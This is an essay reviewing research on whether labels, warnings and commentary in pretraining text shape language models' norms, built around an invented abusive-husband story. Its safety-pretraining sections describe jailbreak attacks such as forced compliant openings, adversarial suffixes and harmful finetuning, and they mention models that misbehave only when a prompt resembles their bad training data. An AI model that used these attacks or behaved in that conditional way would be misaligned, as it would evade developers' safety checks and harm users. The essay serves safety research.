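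Ordinary text counteracts absorption. When the model predicts an excuse in an advice column and the text has criticism instead, training lowers the probability of the excuse in that setting. In the example, 90% of quarrels provide this correction. Absorption should therefore be worst on subjects that nonfiction rarely covers from the angle fiction takes. Many articles cover coercive control, but there can't be many honest first-person accounts by a contented abuser, so a model may have little besides fiction to learn that voice from.

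### Leaving the choice to post-training

The persona selection model of Marks and colleagues is the most developed account of post-training as a choice among characters. They don't claim the idea is original, and they credit several earlier writers, including Hubinger and colleagues. The case for labels and the case for selection therefore draw on the same view of language models as predictors.

On this account, each reply that developers reinforce in post-training is evidence about what the Assistant is like, because only some characters would have given it. Users deal mainly with the Assistant, so the model can contain a vivid villain who never answers their questions.

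*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) adds that a persona needs consistent values but not consistent behaviour. Someone can write stiffly at work and casually to friends and still be one persona. Daniel might be charming to his colleagues and still be the persona who locks the front door.

Marks and colleagues also discuss a stricter version, in which finetuning amounts to conditioning. The model starts with a range of hypotheses about the source of a text, and each training example shifts weight towards the hypotheses that predicted it. In the invented example, suppose post-training includes five quarrels that the Assistant handles without violence. A nonviolent outcome has a probability of 40% in dark fiction and 98% elsewhere, so each quarrel multiplies the odds of dark fiction by 0.40/0.98, or about 0.41. If the five are independent, the chance of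 dark fiction falls from 10% to about 0.13%, and predicted violence falls from 7.8% to 2.1%. For the model whose labels were 30% incomplete, predicted violence falls from 3.9% to 2.0%. The five examples therefore reduce the difference made by the labels from 3.9 percentage points to less than 0.1.

Marks and colleagues think this strict version is probably too strong, partly because post-training seems to add a few things the base model lacked. Even if it were right, the calculation depends on replies that Daniel would have been unlikely to give. A thousand helpful replies about tax forms would not change the odds, because Daniel can presumably explain a tax form as well as anyone, and so both hypotheses predict those replies equally well. Developers do train on obviously dangerous requests, but a man's question about how to get his girlfriend to stay home for the weekend may not look dangerous.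 Labels could still matter for requests like his, which post-training has hardly covered.

The choice of character may also depend on context. Dubiński and colleagues describe "conditional personas" in models that passed standard tests but misbehaved when a prompt resembled their bad training data. So a developer could select a kind Assistant for nearly every conversation and still get a character more like Daniel when the prompt resembles one of his stories.

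AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* takes a firmer line. The forecasting group regards pretraining as a minority influence on a model's final behavior, and points out that Claude 4 mostly acts like the helpful assistant it was trained to be and not like the Terminator. If stories about AI have so little effect on an AI, a story about a husband should have even less, since the Assistant has less in common with him. However, developers watch for behavior like the Terminator's, and they could much more easily miss advice that slightly favors a controlling boyfriend.

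Experiments on AI stories differ in how much of the stories' effect remains after further training. Tice and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, found that post-training weakened the effects of text about good and bad AIs but did not remove them. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that the effects of the bad examples tended to disappear after training on reasoning tasks.

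Even if selection is the right account, framing can matter in at least two ways. It can change the starting odds, as in the calculation above, and it can supply a character. The speaker in the note above Daniel's story knows exactly what Daniel is and says so. Stripping the note removes that speaker from the training text and leaves Daniel. Minder and colleagues deliberately added such a voice by inserting first-person moral reflections into pretraining documents, and found that the benefits shrank when post-training did not connect the Assistant to that voice. So even a hundred thousand disapproving notes might have little effect on an assistant if post-training never connects it to their authors.

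Marks and colleagues raise the stranger possibility that the model predicts an entire story with the Assistant in it. They mention *Breaking Bad*, whose hero starts out decent and becomes corrupt. An Assistant that starts with no bad traits could then go wrong because the model is predicting a story in which it does. Genre labels might help by making an unlabelled conversation look less like the start of a story, though both the problem and this remedy are speculative.

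### What would settle it

The disagreement comes down to four questions, and each calls for a different measurement.

**Do labels add information?** Hubinger and colleagues describe a test for this, which they credit to Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds. During training, the metadata appears at random points in each document, always after the same opening marker. A researcher can then put that marker after any piece of text and see what metadata the model predicts. Applied to the boyfriend's message, this would show how strongly the model associates the wording with "domestic abuse" before any label has appeared. If the model gives the tag almost no chance here and for most everyday requests, labels are redundant. If it often gives the tag a substantial chance, labels add information. On whole stories, the test should cover the author's attitude as well as the genre, since a model might predict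 one easily and the other hardly at all.

**Do labels govern what the model learns?** A label can be informative and still not stop the model from picking up the conduct in the story. The test is to compare a model trained on true labels with one trained on shuffled labels, using prompts that carry no label. If the model trained on true labels behaves better, that would favour the view that framing matters. If both behave equally badly, and worse than a model that never saw the stories, that would favour absorption.

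**Do the stories affect default conduct?** Answering this requires comparing the model trained on bare stories with the one trained on no stories, both before and after post-training. If the two differ as base models but not as assistants, that would favour selection. If they still differ as assistants, post-training leaves an effect that labels could prevent. If they never differ, even on prompts that sound like dark fiction, the model was keeping the stories separate without labels.

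The invented example roughly shows the pattern each answer predicts for the four models. All the figures are for an unlabelled quarrel. In the second row the quarrel has ordinary wording, and in the other rows it has no other cues.

| If this is right | True labels | No labels | Shuffled labels | No stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels govern what the model learns | 2.0% | 7.8% | 7.8% | 2.0% |
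| The wording is enough | 2.0% | 2.3% | 2.3% | 2.0% |
| The model absorbs content regardless | 7.8% | 7.8% | 7.8% | 2.0% |
| Post-training decides (after five good replies) | 2.0% | 2.1% | 2.1% | 2.0% |

No affordable experiment would detect a gap of 0.3 points, given how much identical training runs can differ, so in practice the rows for wording and post-training would look the same. This is another reason to test the base models too. The test set also needs messages that could pass for the opening of a story, because plainly worded requests would make labels look useless under almost any theory.

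**Do models apply separate norms inside fiction?** The mixture depends on a model being able to rate an act as likely in one frame and unlikely in another without either estimate affecting the other. People do something similar. Marks and colleagues observe that a child praised for bullying learns to bully, while a child praised for playing a bully in the school play learns to act. But their analogy is about post-training, where the Assistant is the one playing the part, whereas pretraining involves no praise and the Assistant isn't in Daniel's story.

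A researcher could ask a finished assistant to write Daniel's next chapter and then, in a separate conversation, to advise the boyfriend. If Daniel is convincing and the advice is sound, that would show that the model keeps separate norms, but explaining why would require comparing the four models. If only the model trained with true labels does both well, the labels made the difference. If the model trained on bare stories does equally well, either in-story cues or post-training was enough, and testing the base models would help to determine which. If the advice gets worse as Daniel gets more convincing, that would suggest absorption.

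Marks and colleagues suggest that traits may also leak in the opposite direction, from the Assistant into other characters, which might be why safety-trained models play villains so badly.

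## Whether a label tells a model more than the text does

Several experiments have tested whether labels add information, though mostly with web addresses and topics rather than content warnings. In this method, called metadata conditioning, researchers pretrain a model with information about each document placed before its text. *Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the benefit with the same kind of mixture as the quarrel example, using Wikipedia and Reddit as the two frames. A few sentences that sound like Reddit can shift an ordinary model's whole prediction towards Reddit, whereas a model given a label for the source doesn't have to infer the source from the text.

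*The Announcement Carries the Cue* (Freeburg, 2026) suggests that a label may still help a model that has already read thousands of words. Five base models predicted prose less well after Freeburg deleted the chapter headings and similar announcements that preceded it. Such lines make up only about 0.5% of the tokens in *Moby-Dick*. But a heading announces what comes next, whereas the warning on Daniel's story appears only once, at the top.

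### Training with web addresses

*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method called MeCo. For the first 90% of training, each document begins with a line such as "URL: en.wikipedia.org", followed by a blank line and the text. The model reads the address but is trained to predict only the document. In early trials, training the model to predict the address as well slightly lowered its later test scores. For the last 10% of training, the documents have no addresses.

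The last stage, on plain text, is needed because a model that has always seen an address comes to depend on it. The main experiments trained models with 1.6 billion parameters on 160 billion tokens of web text. After ordinary training, a model averaged 55.7 on ten tests of knowledge and common sense. A model trained with addresses throughout, then tested without them, averaged 50.3. Switching to plain text for the last tenth of training raised the average to 56.7. An ordinary model needed 240 billion tokens to reach that score, so MeCo used a third less data.

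MeCo did not make the model better at predicting unlabelled text. The MeCo model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 13.3, compared with 13.2 for the ordinary model and 12.9 for the one that saw more data. Gao and colleagues trained each model only once, though they argue that results vary little between runs.

They also replaced each site's address with a random string, and the average stayed at 56.7. The model apparently benefited from knowing which documents belonged together, regardless of what the label meant. A meaningless code shared by every story with an abusive narrator might therefore help as much as the tag "domestic abuse". But no such code could convey that Daniel's author disapproves of him. That disapproval is the part of the framing that matters most for norms, and the efficiency result has little bearing on it.

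As a side effect, the final stage also removes the evidence against dark fiction that a missing label gave in the quarrel example. Every document has an address in the first stage and none has one in the last, so a missing address carries no information about the kind of document. If the tags on dark stories followed the same schedule, dark fiction would make up 10% of the unlabelled quarrels. A well-calibrated model would then predict violence with a probability of 7.8%, as if the stories had never had tags.

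Developers could avoid this by keeping the tags on dark stories until the end of training. Most documents have no content warning, so the model would still train on plenty of unlabelled text.

### Steering with a chosen address

Gao and colleagues then placed web addresses before the prompts in their tests. Addresses chosen to suit each test, such as the invented www.factquizmaster.com, raised the MeCo model's average score from 56.7 to 57.2 and hardly changed the ordinary model's. In a harder version of one common-sense test, with no worked examples in the prompt, the MeCo model scored 54.7 without an address, 60.9 with a trivia site's address and 53.6 with 4chan's.

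To measure harmful text, they sampled 4,096 short passages from each model and scored them with Detoxify, an automatic toxicity classifier. Starting the prompt with en.wikipedia.org lowered the average toxicity of both models' output, and the effect was larger for MeCo. The drop is unsurprising, since encyclopedia articles contain few insults. It is more interesting that the MeCo model still associated a way of writing with its label after a final training stage without labels.

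That supports one premise of the case for framing, that a model can learn to behave differently depending on a marker. But it concerns prompts that carry the marker, and the boyfriend won't type a web address above his message. A developer could add one for him, perhaps a counselling service's address. Detoxify wouldn't help check the result, because advice to hide the car keys can be polite. Gao and colleagues did not study how any of this interacts with post-training.

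### Which kind of label a content warning resembles

Web addresses may be a poor stand-in for warnings. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on educational web pages and compared three kinds of label: the page's full address, a score for educational quality, and a pair of labels for topic and format, with 24 options for each. They left 10% of the text unlabelled throughout training, rather than saving the unlabelled text for the end.

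With full web addresses, a model needed only 60 billion tokens to match the test scores of ordinary training on 100 billion. Quality scores and topic and format labels gave no speed-up. The researchers' own run of MeCo gave none either, which they attributed to possible differences in data, models and test software. The size of the benefit from addresses is therefore less certain than it appears from either paper's headline figure.

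The same group's follow-up, *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025), traces the failures to coarse labels. The quality scores had been rounded to three levels. With two-digit scores, the speed-up matched that of web addresses. Topic and format labels also began to help once a language model could describe each page freely instead of choosing from a list.

| Label before the text | Tokens needed to match 100 billion of ordinary training | Closest kind of framing |
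|---|---|---|
| Full web address | 60 billion | The site a story came from |
| Quality score, three levels | No saving | An age rating |
| Quality score, two digits | 60 billion | None |
| Topic and format from fixed lists | No saving | A genre label or a required warning |
| Topic and format described freely | 80 billion | An author's own tags |

AO3's four required warnings are also coarse, so they belong with the labels that gave no speed-up. The label "unreliable narrator" is more like the free descriptions. Gao and colleagues also found that two- or three-word topics written by a language model worked about as well as web addresses.

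An author's note is harder to classify because it is very specific but appears above only one story, so it can't group stories together. The nearest equivalent may be the last part of a web address, which often summarises the page. The follow-up study suggests that models copy words from this part into their predictions. On its own, it barely raised the average score, from 46.7 to 46.9. A model could likewise use the note "Daniel is an abuser" to predict that the name Daniel will appear, without learning anything about abuse.

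Some of the benefit may come from the added tokens themselves rather than the information in them. In the follow-up, five new tokens that were the same on every document raised the average to 47.1, compared with 47.7 for full addresses. The model had learned to attend to these tokens differently depending on a document's quality. This is another reason for a label study to include shuffled labels.

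Labels that don't speed up training can still steer a model's output. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi amplified the difference a label made to a model's predictions. With a label for fashion blogs applied at high strength, a model wrote that Julius Caesar was assassinated because "he wore too much jewelry". They also had models continue prompts about health, using the topic label "Health" and a format label for informative articles, and GPT-4o scored the results out of 10. The model trained on such labels scored 9.07 with them and 8.01 without. The labels didn't help a model trained without labels, which scored 7.66 with them and 7.75 without.

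A content warning would probably also have little effect on a model's general ability but a strong effect on what it writes when the warning is present. Researchers who looked only at benchmark scores would wrongly conclude that the warning did nothing.

### Recognising a frame without its label

Training with labels might also make a model perform worse when they are absent. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues, 2025) tested this with artificial languages, where the meaning of each label was known exactly. A program generated each sequence of symbols in five steps, using one of two sets of rules at each step, which gave 32 possible grammars. The labels revealed which rules were used at none, one, three or all five of the steps. Half of the training sequences had these labels, and the other half had blanks instead.

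The researchers then gave each model the start of an unlabelled sequence and checked whether it could finish it grammatically.

| Choices revealed in training | 5-token prompt | 10 tokens | 25 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 83% | 82% | 83% |
| One | 80% | 82% | 88% | 86% |
| Three | 7% | 88% | 88% | 86% |
| All five | 0% | 74% | 83% | 82% |

The models trained with detailed labels failed almost completely on five-token prompts. On longer prompts, partial labels improved results by a few points, but full labels made little difference. Without labels, all the models had the same average error in predicting the next token, so the problem would not have shown up in this ordinary measure of training progress.

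To find out why, Higuchi and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict the hidden choices from each model's internal activity. After five tokens, the classifiers did no better than chance on models trained with three or five choices revealed. By 50 or 100 tokens, the gap between these models and the one trained without labels had largely closed.

Their explanation uses the same two factors as the mixture. A model has to identify the grammar and continue the sequence given that grammar. Labels make the second task easier to learn, but a labelled sequence gives the model no practice at the first because the label already provides the answer. The better continuations therefore show only when the prompt is long enough for the model to identify the grammar.

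Applied to fiction, this suggests that a model raised on labelled stories might be worse at recognising an unlabelled one from its opening lines. The boyfriend's message is short, so he could be the one to suffer. Suppose missing labels carry no information, as in MeCo, and the model can't tell from two sentences whether it is reading dark fiction. It then falls back on the overall rate of 10% and predicts violence at 7.8%, even if the message is worded like ordinary text. The model trained without labels predicted 2.3% for such a message. (For a message worded like a grim story, the same failure would lower the prediction, from 19.4% to 7.8%.)

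Results on natural text support this only in part. The model that Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi trained with web addresses scored 47.8 when the prompt included five worked examples, compared with 46.7 for the ordinary model. Without examples, the scores were 46.9 and 46.7. The gain depended on longer prompts, but performance did not collapse with shorter ones as it did in the grammar study.

The follow-up gives more direct evidence for the opposite conclusion. Fan, Hashemi and colleagues left the label empty, gave each model up to the first 100 tokens of a document, and trained classifiers on the model's internal activity to identify the document's topic, quality or author. The classifiers did worst with the ordinary model on all three. The other models represented these properties better even though they had less practice without labels than the models in the grammar study, because labels appeared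 on 90% of their training text rather than half.

One plausible reason is that a label in the artificial language fixes the rules that generate the text, whereas "health article" leaves almost everything about a page undetermined. A model that reads the label on a real document still has to rely heavily on the wording. If so, the warning "domestic abuse" should be fairly safe to include, since it leaves the model a great deal to learn about Daniel from the text.

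But 100 tokens is a decent-sized paragraph, and the gap in the grammar study had also mostly closed by that length. The boyfriend's message might have only 30 tokens. Recognising the topic of an educational web page is also much easier than telling that a narrator is lying about his wife. The worry about short prompts is therefore somewhat weaker for web pages, but it remains open for fiction.

### Putting the label after the text

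When a label comes after a document, the model also learns to predict the label from the text. In the follow-up, Fan and colleagues trained models this way too. With either free-form descriptions of topic and format or coarse quality scores, the models matched ordinary training with 20% fewer tokens. Two-digit quality scores gave almost no gain in this position. The model predicted these scores very accurately, and the researchers suspect that training focused too heavily on predicting them.

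If Daniel's author had put her note after the last line, a model would have to infer her verdict from the sister's silence and the locked door. With the note at the top, the model sees the verdict before it reads the story. The tender-romance version contains no sign of disapproval, so the model could learn from it only how often writers add a disapproving note to such stories.

At least one developer has used labels at a much larger scale. *Step 3.5 Flash* (StepFun Team, 2026) describes a 196-billion-parameter model whose pretraining documents began with a readable line giving the content type (such as code, book, paper or web), language, domain and source. For roughly the first 3.8 trillion tokens, the model also learned to predict this line. StepFun then stopped counting errors on it, assuming the model had learned to use it by then.

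Because the line came first, predicting it would mainly have taught the model how common each type of document was. "Book" covers novels and chemistry textbooks, so the content type alone would not have marked Daniel's story as fiction. StepFun's account of the method reports no test of how it affects what models learn about norms.

### Better predictions and changed norms

Most of these experiments measured school knowledge, common sense or the ability to predict text. Social IQA, a set of questions about everyday social situations, is the standard test that comes closest to measuring what a model knows about norms. A model trained with MeCo scored 52.6 on it, while one trained the ordinary way scored 54.2. In the study by Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi, adding web addresses raised the score from 41.5 to 41.7. Neither result suggests that labels improve a model's understanding of how people treat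 each other, and the test's questions aren't about whether anyone behaved well.

Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) did test norms in *MAPLE*, which also came closest to a straightforward comparison of kept and stripped labels. They trained models from scratch on 41.9 billion tokens of English-language news, either with the web address, country and continent above each article or without them. Their main test used questions whose answers depend on the country, such as which agency publishes census figures, and checked whether the model's preference shifted correctly when the country changed.

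Both versions received the country name at test time. With three billion parameters, the model trained with labels shifted correctly on 24.1% of the question pairs, compared with 21.4% for the model trained on the articles alone. Training with labels made the model slightly better at using a country name.

The larger model trained with labels also gained 5.1 points on NormAd, a test of norms in different cultures, and 8.4 points on GlobalOpinionQA, which covers opinions around the world. These gains are the best evidence here that keeping labels can improve norm knowledge, but they come from single training runs, so some of the improvement could be luck. Mukherjee and colleagues' other tests suggest that the full benefit requires a label at test time as well as in training.

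The labels also served a different purpose from a content warning. A country name identifies which of several real norms applies, while the warning on Daniel's story marks conduct that its author rejects. A model might handle country names well and content warnings badly. Mukherjee and colleagues recommend that developers keep geographic metadata, but extending that advice to fiction would rest on analogy, and none of their tests measured default conduct.

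Their paired test could be adapted, however, and they suggest using it wherever a label decides between competing valid answers. A researcher could give a model the words "I kept her car keys because" under Daniel's tags and again under the address of an advice column. A model that ties conduct to its context should be more likely to continue with an excuse under the tags and with an admission of wrongdoing under the address. The boyfriend's message has neither label, so the test would need a third version with no label, given to models trained with and without the tags.

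## Whether warnings added in pretraining change harmful behaviour

Several research groups have added warnings to pretraining text and measured how often models trained on it produced harmful text or complied with harmful requests. Most of the text was web pages rather than stories, and software rather than authors wrote the warnings, so the results apply to a story like Daniel's only by analogy.

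### Marking sentences as good or bad

The experiments that prompted Dearnaley's tagging scheme used very small models. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) trained models with 124 million parameters on 3.32 billion tokens from the Pile. They split each document into sentences and used Detoxify to estimate the probability that each sentence was toxic. They put a marker meaning "good" before sentences that scored below a chosen threshold and one meaning "bad" before the rest. Researchers call such markers control tokens because a developer can use them later to steer what the model writes.

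The model trained on both kinds of sentence, but at test time the researchers always started its output with the "good" marker. The average toxicity of 4,096 samples was 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 for a model trained on the same text without markers. The researchers also tried filtering the data, discarding the documents with the worst average scores and training repeatedly on what was left. Filtering reduced toxicity less than the markers did and, unlike the markers, made the model worse at predicting the last word of a passage.

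Ordinary models that got the markers only in a final stretch of training never did as well as the one that had them from the start. Putting a marker before every sentence also worked substantially better than putting one at the top of the document, where AO3 puts its warnings.

Every score for the model with control tokens came from text generated after "good", so the results don't show how it behaves without a marker, which is the case that matters most for the boyfriend. A developer could add "good" before every reply, but that would help only if the sentences had been marked correctly. Detoxify would probably have rated nearly all of Daniel's sentences as good, since he never swears or threatens anyone. Detoxify also graded the final output, so the scores don't capture harm that it overlooks.

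The protection was also incomplete. Korbak and colleagues had another language model search for prompts that would draw out offensive replies. Over ten rounds, the model with control tokens stayed much less toxic than the ordinary one, by up to a factor of ten, but its toxicity was still rising when the search ended.

### A tag for unsafe text

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, built a model called SafeLM, which has 1.7 billion parameters and was the first of these models to go through safety post-training. They scored web text from 0 (safe) to 5 (highly unsafe) and made three changes to the data:

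- **Rewriting.** A language model turned text with scores of 1 to 3 into lessons, talks and conversations for middle-school pupils. The instructions were to keep the ideas, explain why each sensitive one was sensitive, and make every sentence safe to read on its own. A web page showing a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, became a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child.
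- **Refusals.** Text with scores of 4 or 5 became dialogues in which an assistant declines a harmful request and gives its reasons.
- **Moral education.** The refusal dialogues then became articles about the principle at stake.

The fourth change was the tag, a special token meaning "potentially unsafe content". The researchers inserted it at random positions in unsafe passages and never in safe text. The number of tags was 5% of the passage's length, or about fifty in a passage of 1,000 tokens. Rates of 3% and 10% worked less well.

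They also designed a decoding method, Safe Beam Search, that uses the tag. As the model writes, the method keeps several candidate continuations and checks how likely the tag is to come next after each one. It discards the half where the tag is most likely, then keeps the most probable of the rest.

The main measure was the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model complies with. It was close to zero for every version immediately after safety post-training. The researchers therefore tested the models again after finetuning them on school mathematics problems, which are harmless, because such finetuning tends to weaken safety training.

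| Training | Attack success rate after the mathematics finetuning |
|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text (score 0) | 43.8% |
| Safest text and rewritten text | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, with moral education | 20.0% |
| Tags in pretraining | about 8% |
| Ordinary pretraining, tags only in finetuning | about 30% |

Training on only the safest text made the model slightly easier to misuse. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model not trained on harmful text doesn't learn how to respond to it. The results of the 4chan experiment were consistent with this.

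Adding the rewritten text lowered the rate by ten points. Of the changes in the table, this is the most like adding a warning in words, because the rewriting instructions included adding warnings around sensitive ideas. But the rewriting also replaced the original text. If a model rewrote Daniel's story this way, the result might be a mother telling her son why a husband shouldn't take his wife's car keys. That could be useful to train on, but it wouldn't be Daniel's story with its label restored.

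### How much of the gain comes from the tag

The fall from 20.0% to about 8% looks like the effect of the tag, but other things changed too:

- The tag was meant to work with Safe Beam Search, so some of the improvement may come from the decoding method.
- Models pretrained with tags also got some tagged examples in post-training, equal to about 10% of one of the safety datasets.
- The tag appeared only in unsafe passages, whereas the 20.0% model had trained on the safest web text and on synthetic text. The tagged model therefore seems to have read harmful passages that the other never saw. In the four-model design, that is more like comparing true labels with no stories than with stripped ones.

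The comparison closest to stripping a warning is between a model pretrained on harmful web text with tags (about 8%) and one pretrained on such text without them (about 30%). Both were later finetuned on tagged examples. The 22-point difference is large, but it probably overstates the effect of the pretraining tags. The 8% figure matches the result for the full recipe, which also included rewritten text, refusals and moral education, while the other model had only ordinary pretraining.

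The three data changes lowered the rate from 38.8% to 20.0%, and tags in finetuning lowered it from 38.8% to about 30%. As a rough estimate, a model with both but no tags in pretraining would score about 11% if the two effects added up, or about 15% if each lowered the rate by a fixed proportion. The pretraining tags would then account for only 3 to 7 points. Identical training runs in the study by Nadkarni and colleagues varied by about that much, so the difference could be partly luck.

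The tag also conveys much less than an author's note. The instructions for scoring web text give 3 points to "depictions of moderate violence" and make no exception for fiction, so a novel that presents a beating as wrong could get the same tag as a post that celebrates one. Daniel's story, which has no weapons, sex or bad language, might score 0 or 1 and get no tag.

Many of the tags may have been wrong as well. Minder and colleagues, who used the classifier released with SafeLM, also used Claude Opus 4.6 to rescore 975 documents that the classifier had scored 5 (severe). Claude rated only 2.7% of them severe and 61% benign, including source code and spam. SafeLM's training labels used the higher of two scores, one from a similar classifier and one from a language model, which would tend to flag even more text.

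### Verdicts after each passage

A tag at a random position can come before the harmful sentence it is meant to mark. *Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from the 4chan experiment, instead puts a verdict after each passage. The researchers divided web pages into passages of up to about 100 words. A small safety classifier labelled each passage "Safe" or "Unsafe" and gave unsafe ones a category, such as "Violent". The researchers put the end-of-document token after each unsafe verdict so that the model would learn to stop there.

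The researchers trained their main models, which had 1.7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages. In post-training, the assistant's replies contained the same kind of verdicts, beginning with one on the user's request. The researchers also trained versions with verdicts only in pretraining or only in post-training, then attacked all the models in two ways. In one attack, they wrote the first 20 characters of a compliant answer and let the model continue. In the other, a program searched for text that, when added to the request, would stop the model from refusing.

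| Verdicts in pretraining | Verdicts in post-training | Complied after a forced opening | Complied after an added string |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 64.2% | 35.7% |
| Yes | No | 65.5% | 60.2% |
| No | Yes | 17.7% | 7.4% |
| Yes | Yes | 7.5% | 1.6% |

Comparing the last two rows isolates the effect of pretraining labels much better than any comparison with SafeLM. Both models trained on the same web pages, had verdicts in post-training and used ordinary decoding. Leaving the verdicts out of pretraining more than doubled how often the model complied after a forced opening. If a verdict is a fair substitute for a warning, this is the best evidence so far that stripping warnings can affect an assistant after post-training.

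The first two rows limit that conclusion, because pretraining verdicts gave no protection when post-training had none. In one attack, the model pretrained with verdicts complied more often. This fits the view that post-training determines which parts of pretraining an assistant uses. AO3's warnings could also fail to protect, because developers don't normally train assistants to write content warnings on their own replies.

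The verdicts also seem to work by helping the model recognise its own harmful output, rather than by making it less inclined to do harm. With verdicts in both pretraining and post-training, the model recognised 91.2% of unsafe responses, compared with 80.4% when it had them only in post-training, though it also raised slightly more false alarms. In the boyfriend example, such a model would have to start a paragraph about hiding the car keys and then recognise what was wrong with it.

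The model might miss the harm in a story like Daniel's, because the classifier that supplied the verdicts checks for recognised categories of harm. A 3,000-word story of this kind would carry about thirty verdicts, probably all "Safe", which could be worse than having no label. In a murder mystery, by contrast, an unsafe verdict at the first killing would teach the model to stop before anyone solved the crime.

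Li and colleagues also tested whether removing or rewriting harmful text is enough, using an invented world of drugs and their effects. They classed "drug B leads to heart failure" as harmless, since a patient might need to know it, and the reverse, "heart failure can be caused by drug B", as harmful, since it tells someone how to cause heart failure. A small model trained without the harmful statements could still infer them, and it answered 30.6% of harmful questions when the researchers forced the opening of its answer. The rate was 43.0% when they kept the harmful statements but reworded them to describe the outcome as dangerous, and 7.6% when they removed those statements and added verdicts to the remaining text.

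Removing every mention of a harmful outcome nearly eliminated harmful answers, but accuracy on legitimate questions fell from 73.5% to 53.9%. Something similar could happen with Daniel's story. A model that has never read it can still infer from ordinary text that someone without car keys will probably stay at home. Labelling or deleting the story can change whether the model suggests hiding the keys, but it can't remove the model's knowledge that hiding them would work.

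The protection that verdicts provide also depends on who controls the model. Under deliberately harmful finetuning, the attack success rate stayed at 7% when the developer mixed in a few examples from the model's original post-training data and prompted the model to begin with a verdict. Without those two measures, it rose to 79.5%. SafeLM's attack success rate exceeded 75% under the same finetuning, and its special decoding method still left the rate above 60%.

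### Reflections that separate depiction from endorsement

Minder and colleagues used full sentences instead of one-word verdicts. They added short first-person reflections to about a tenth of the training documents, then trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens and 3-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens. The reflections averaged 53 tokens, and each appeared at a random point in the text. A language model wrote each one using only the preceding text and a list of 35 values that the researchers called a constitution.

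The model that wrote the reflections was instructed to distinguish texts "endorsing/normalizing/instructing harm" from those merely depicting, discussing or reporting it, a distinction the earlier tags ignored. It had to comment in both cases, but in a tone that reflected the difference. The instructions also describe fictional conflict as "storytelling, not endorsement". On sexual violence, the constitution distinguishes a novel that depicts an assault to show its consequences from one that presents it as titillating. A judging model helped the researchers choose among candidate writers. It had to reject any reflection that scored 2 or less out of 5 for relevance, and its examples of a 2 included treating comedy as endorsement.

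A reflection could therefore give much more insight into Daniel's story than a tag. Halfway through the story, it might point out that he calls his wife clumsy and is pleased that her sister has stopped calling. It could even criticize the tender-romance version, because the constitution condemns coercion and manipulation however a story presents them. That criticism would express the constitution's view, though, which may not be the author's.

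However, Daniel's story probably wouldn't have received a reflection. The researchers annotated every document that the SafeLM classifier scored 3 or higher, plus a random sample of lower-scoring documents with the same total number of tokens. If his story scored below 3, it had about a 6% chance of being in that sample.

The main tests compared models with the same post-training, in which the assistant's replies expressed similar values. The larger model with reflections throughout pretraining scored 66.7% on a multiple-choice test of the constitution, compared with 55.2% for an ordinary model. It also chose the risky option 18 percentage points less often on a separate set of moral dilemmas.

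One question in the constitution test is closer to Daniel's conduct than the requests for bombs and malware in most safety tests. Sam has passed every medical check and decided to donate a kidney to a stranger. Sam's brother Adam is uneasy but is helping with the paperwork. The correct answer is to complete the forms as Sam decided, and one wrong answer is to hold them back while the family tries to talk Sam out of it. The question tests the principle that good intentions don't justify taking over someone else's decision. But picking the best of four options is easier than identifying the issue unprompted in a message from a worried boyfriend, and the researchers measured the probabilities of the answers rather than having the model write advice.

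Another experiment suggests that some of what the assistant expressed came from pretraining. For five articles of the constitution, one at a time, the researchers removed every post-training example that cited the article. The model with reflections still cited the missing articles, at 21% of its normal rate on average, while the ordinary model never did. Before post-training, however, the two models had scored about the same on the constitution test, at 52.1% and 49.3%.

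### Why the reflections had an effect

During training, the researchers prevented the model from using the reflection when it predicted the rest of each document, so it learned to predict Daniel's next excuse as if nobody had commented on him. The gains from the reflections therefore can't come from tying his conduct to a label, which is how framing is supposed to help. More likely, the model learned the voice of someone who reads such text and disapproves, and post-training then connected the assistant to that voice.

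Variations on the 1.7-billion-parameter model offer some support. Replacing the reflections with neutral summaries left the model close to an ordinary one on the constitution test, so extra text alone was not enough. Writing the reflections in the third person also removed most of the gain, as did training the model to predict the reflections on harmful documents but not the documents themselves. These differences are small, since scores for the main models of this size ranged only from 26% to 37%, and guessing would give 25%.

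If the third-person result holds up, the grammar of a warning could matter. An author's note like "Daniel is an abuser. Please don't take his side of it for mine" expresses the speaker's opinion, which a tag like "domestic abuse" doesn't do. Tags may help a model identify the kind of story, but the note gives it more of the speaker's character to learn from. But the experimental reflections all came from one consistent persona, while authors' notes come from thousands of people with different attitudes toward their villains, including fondness.

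The effect also varied with the kind of safety the researchers measured. Adding the reflections only near the end of pretraining was enough to make the model resist attempts to trick it into giving harmful answers, but did little to improve its choices in moral dilemmas. Someone who tested only resistance to these attempts could conclude that adding reflections earlier was unnecessary.

### Comparing tags, warnings and commentary

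No study has compared a bare tag, a warning before the text and commentary after it on the same documents. The experiments differ in what they ask the model to predict:

| Form | Nearest experiment | What the model can learn | How it might handle Daniel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare tag within the text | SafeLM | That certain text tends to have the tag nearby | Probably no tag, because nothing in the story is explicit |
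| Warning before the text | "Good" and "bad" markers | To predict different text after different labels | Useful only if the label is right and its effect lasts through the story |
| One-word verdict after the text | Li and colleagues | To judge what it has just read or written | Probably "Safe" after every passage |
| Comment within the text that later text can't use | Minder and colleagues | How a particular speaker would judge the text so far | Could identify the coercion, if the commenter notices it |

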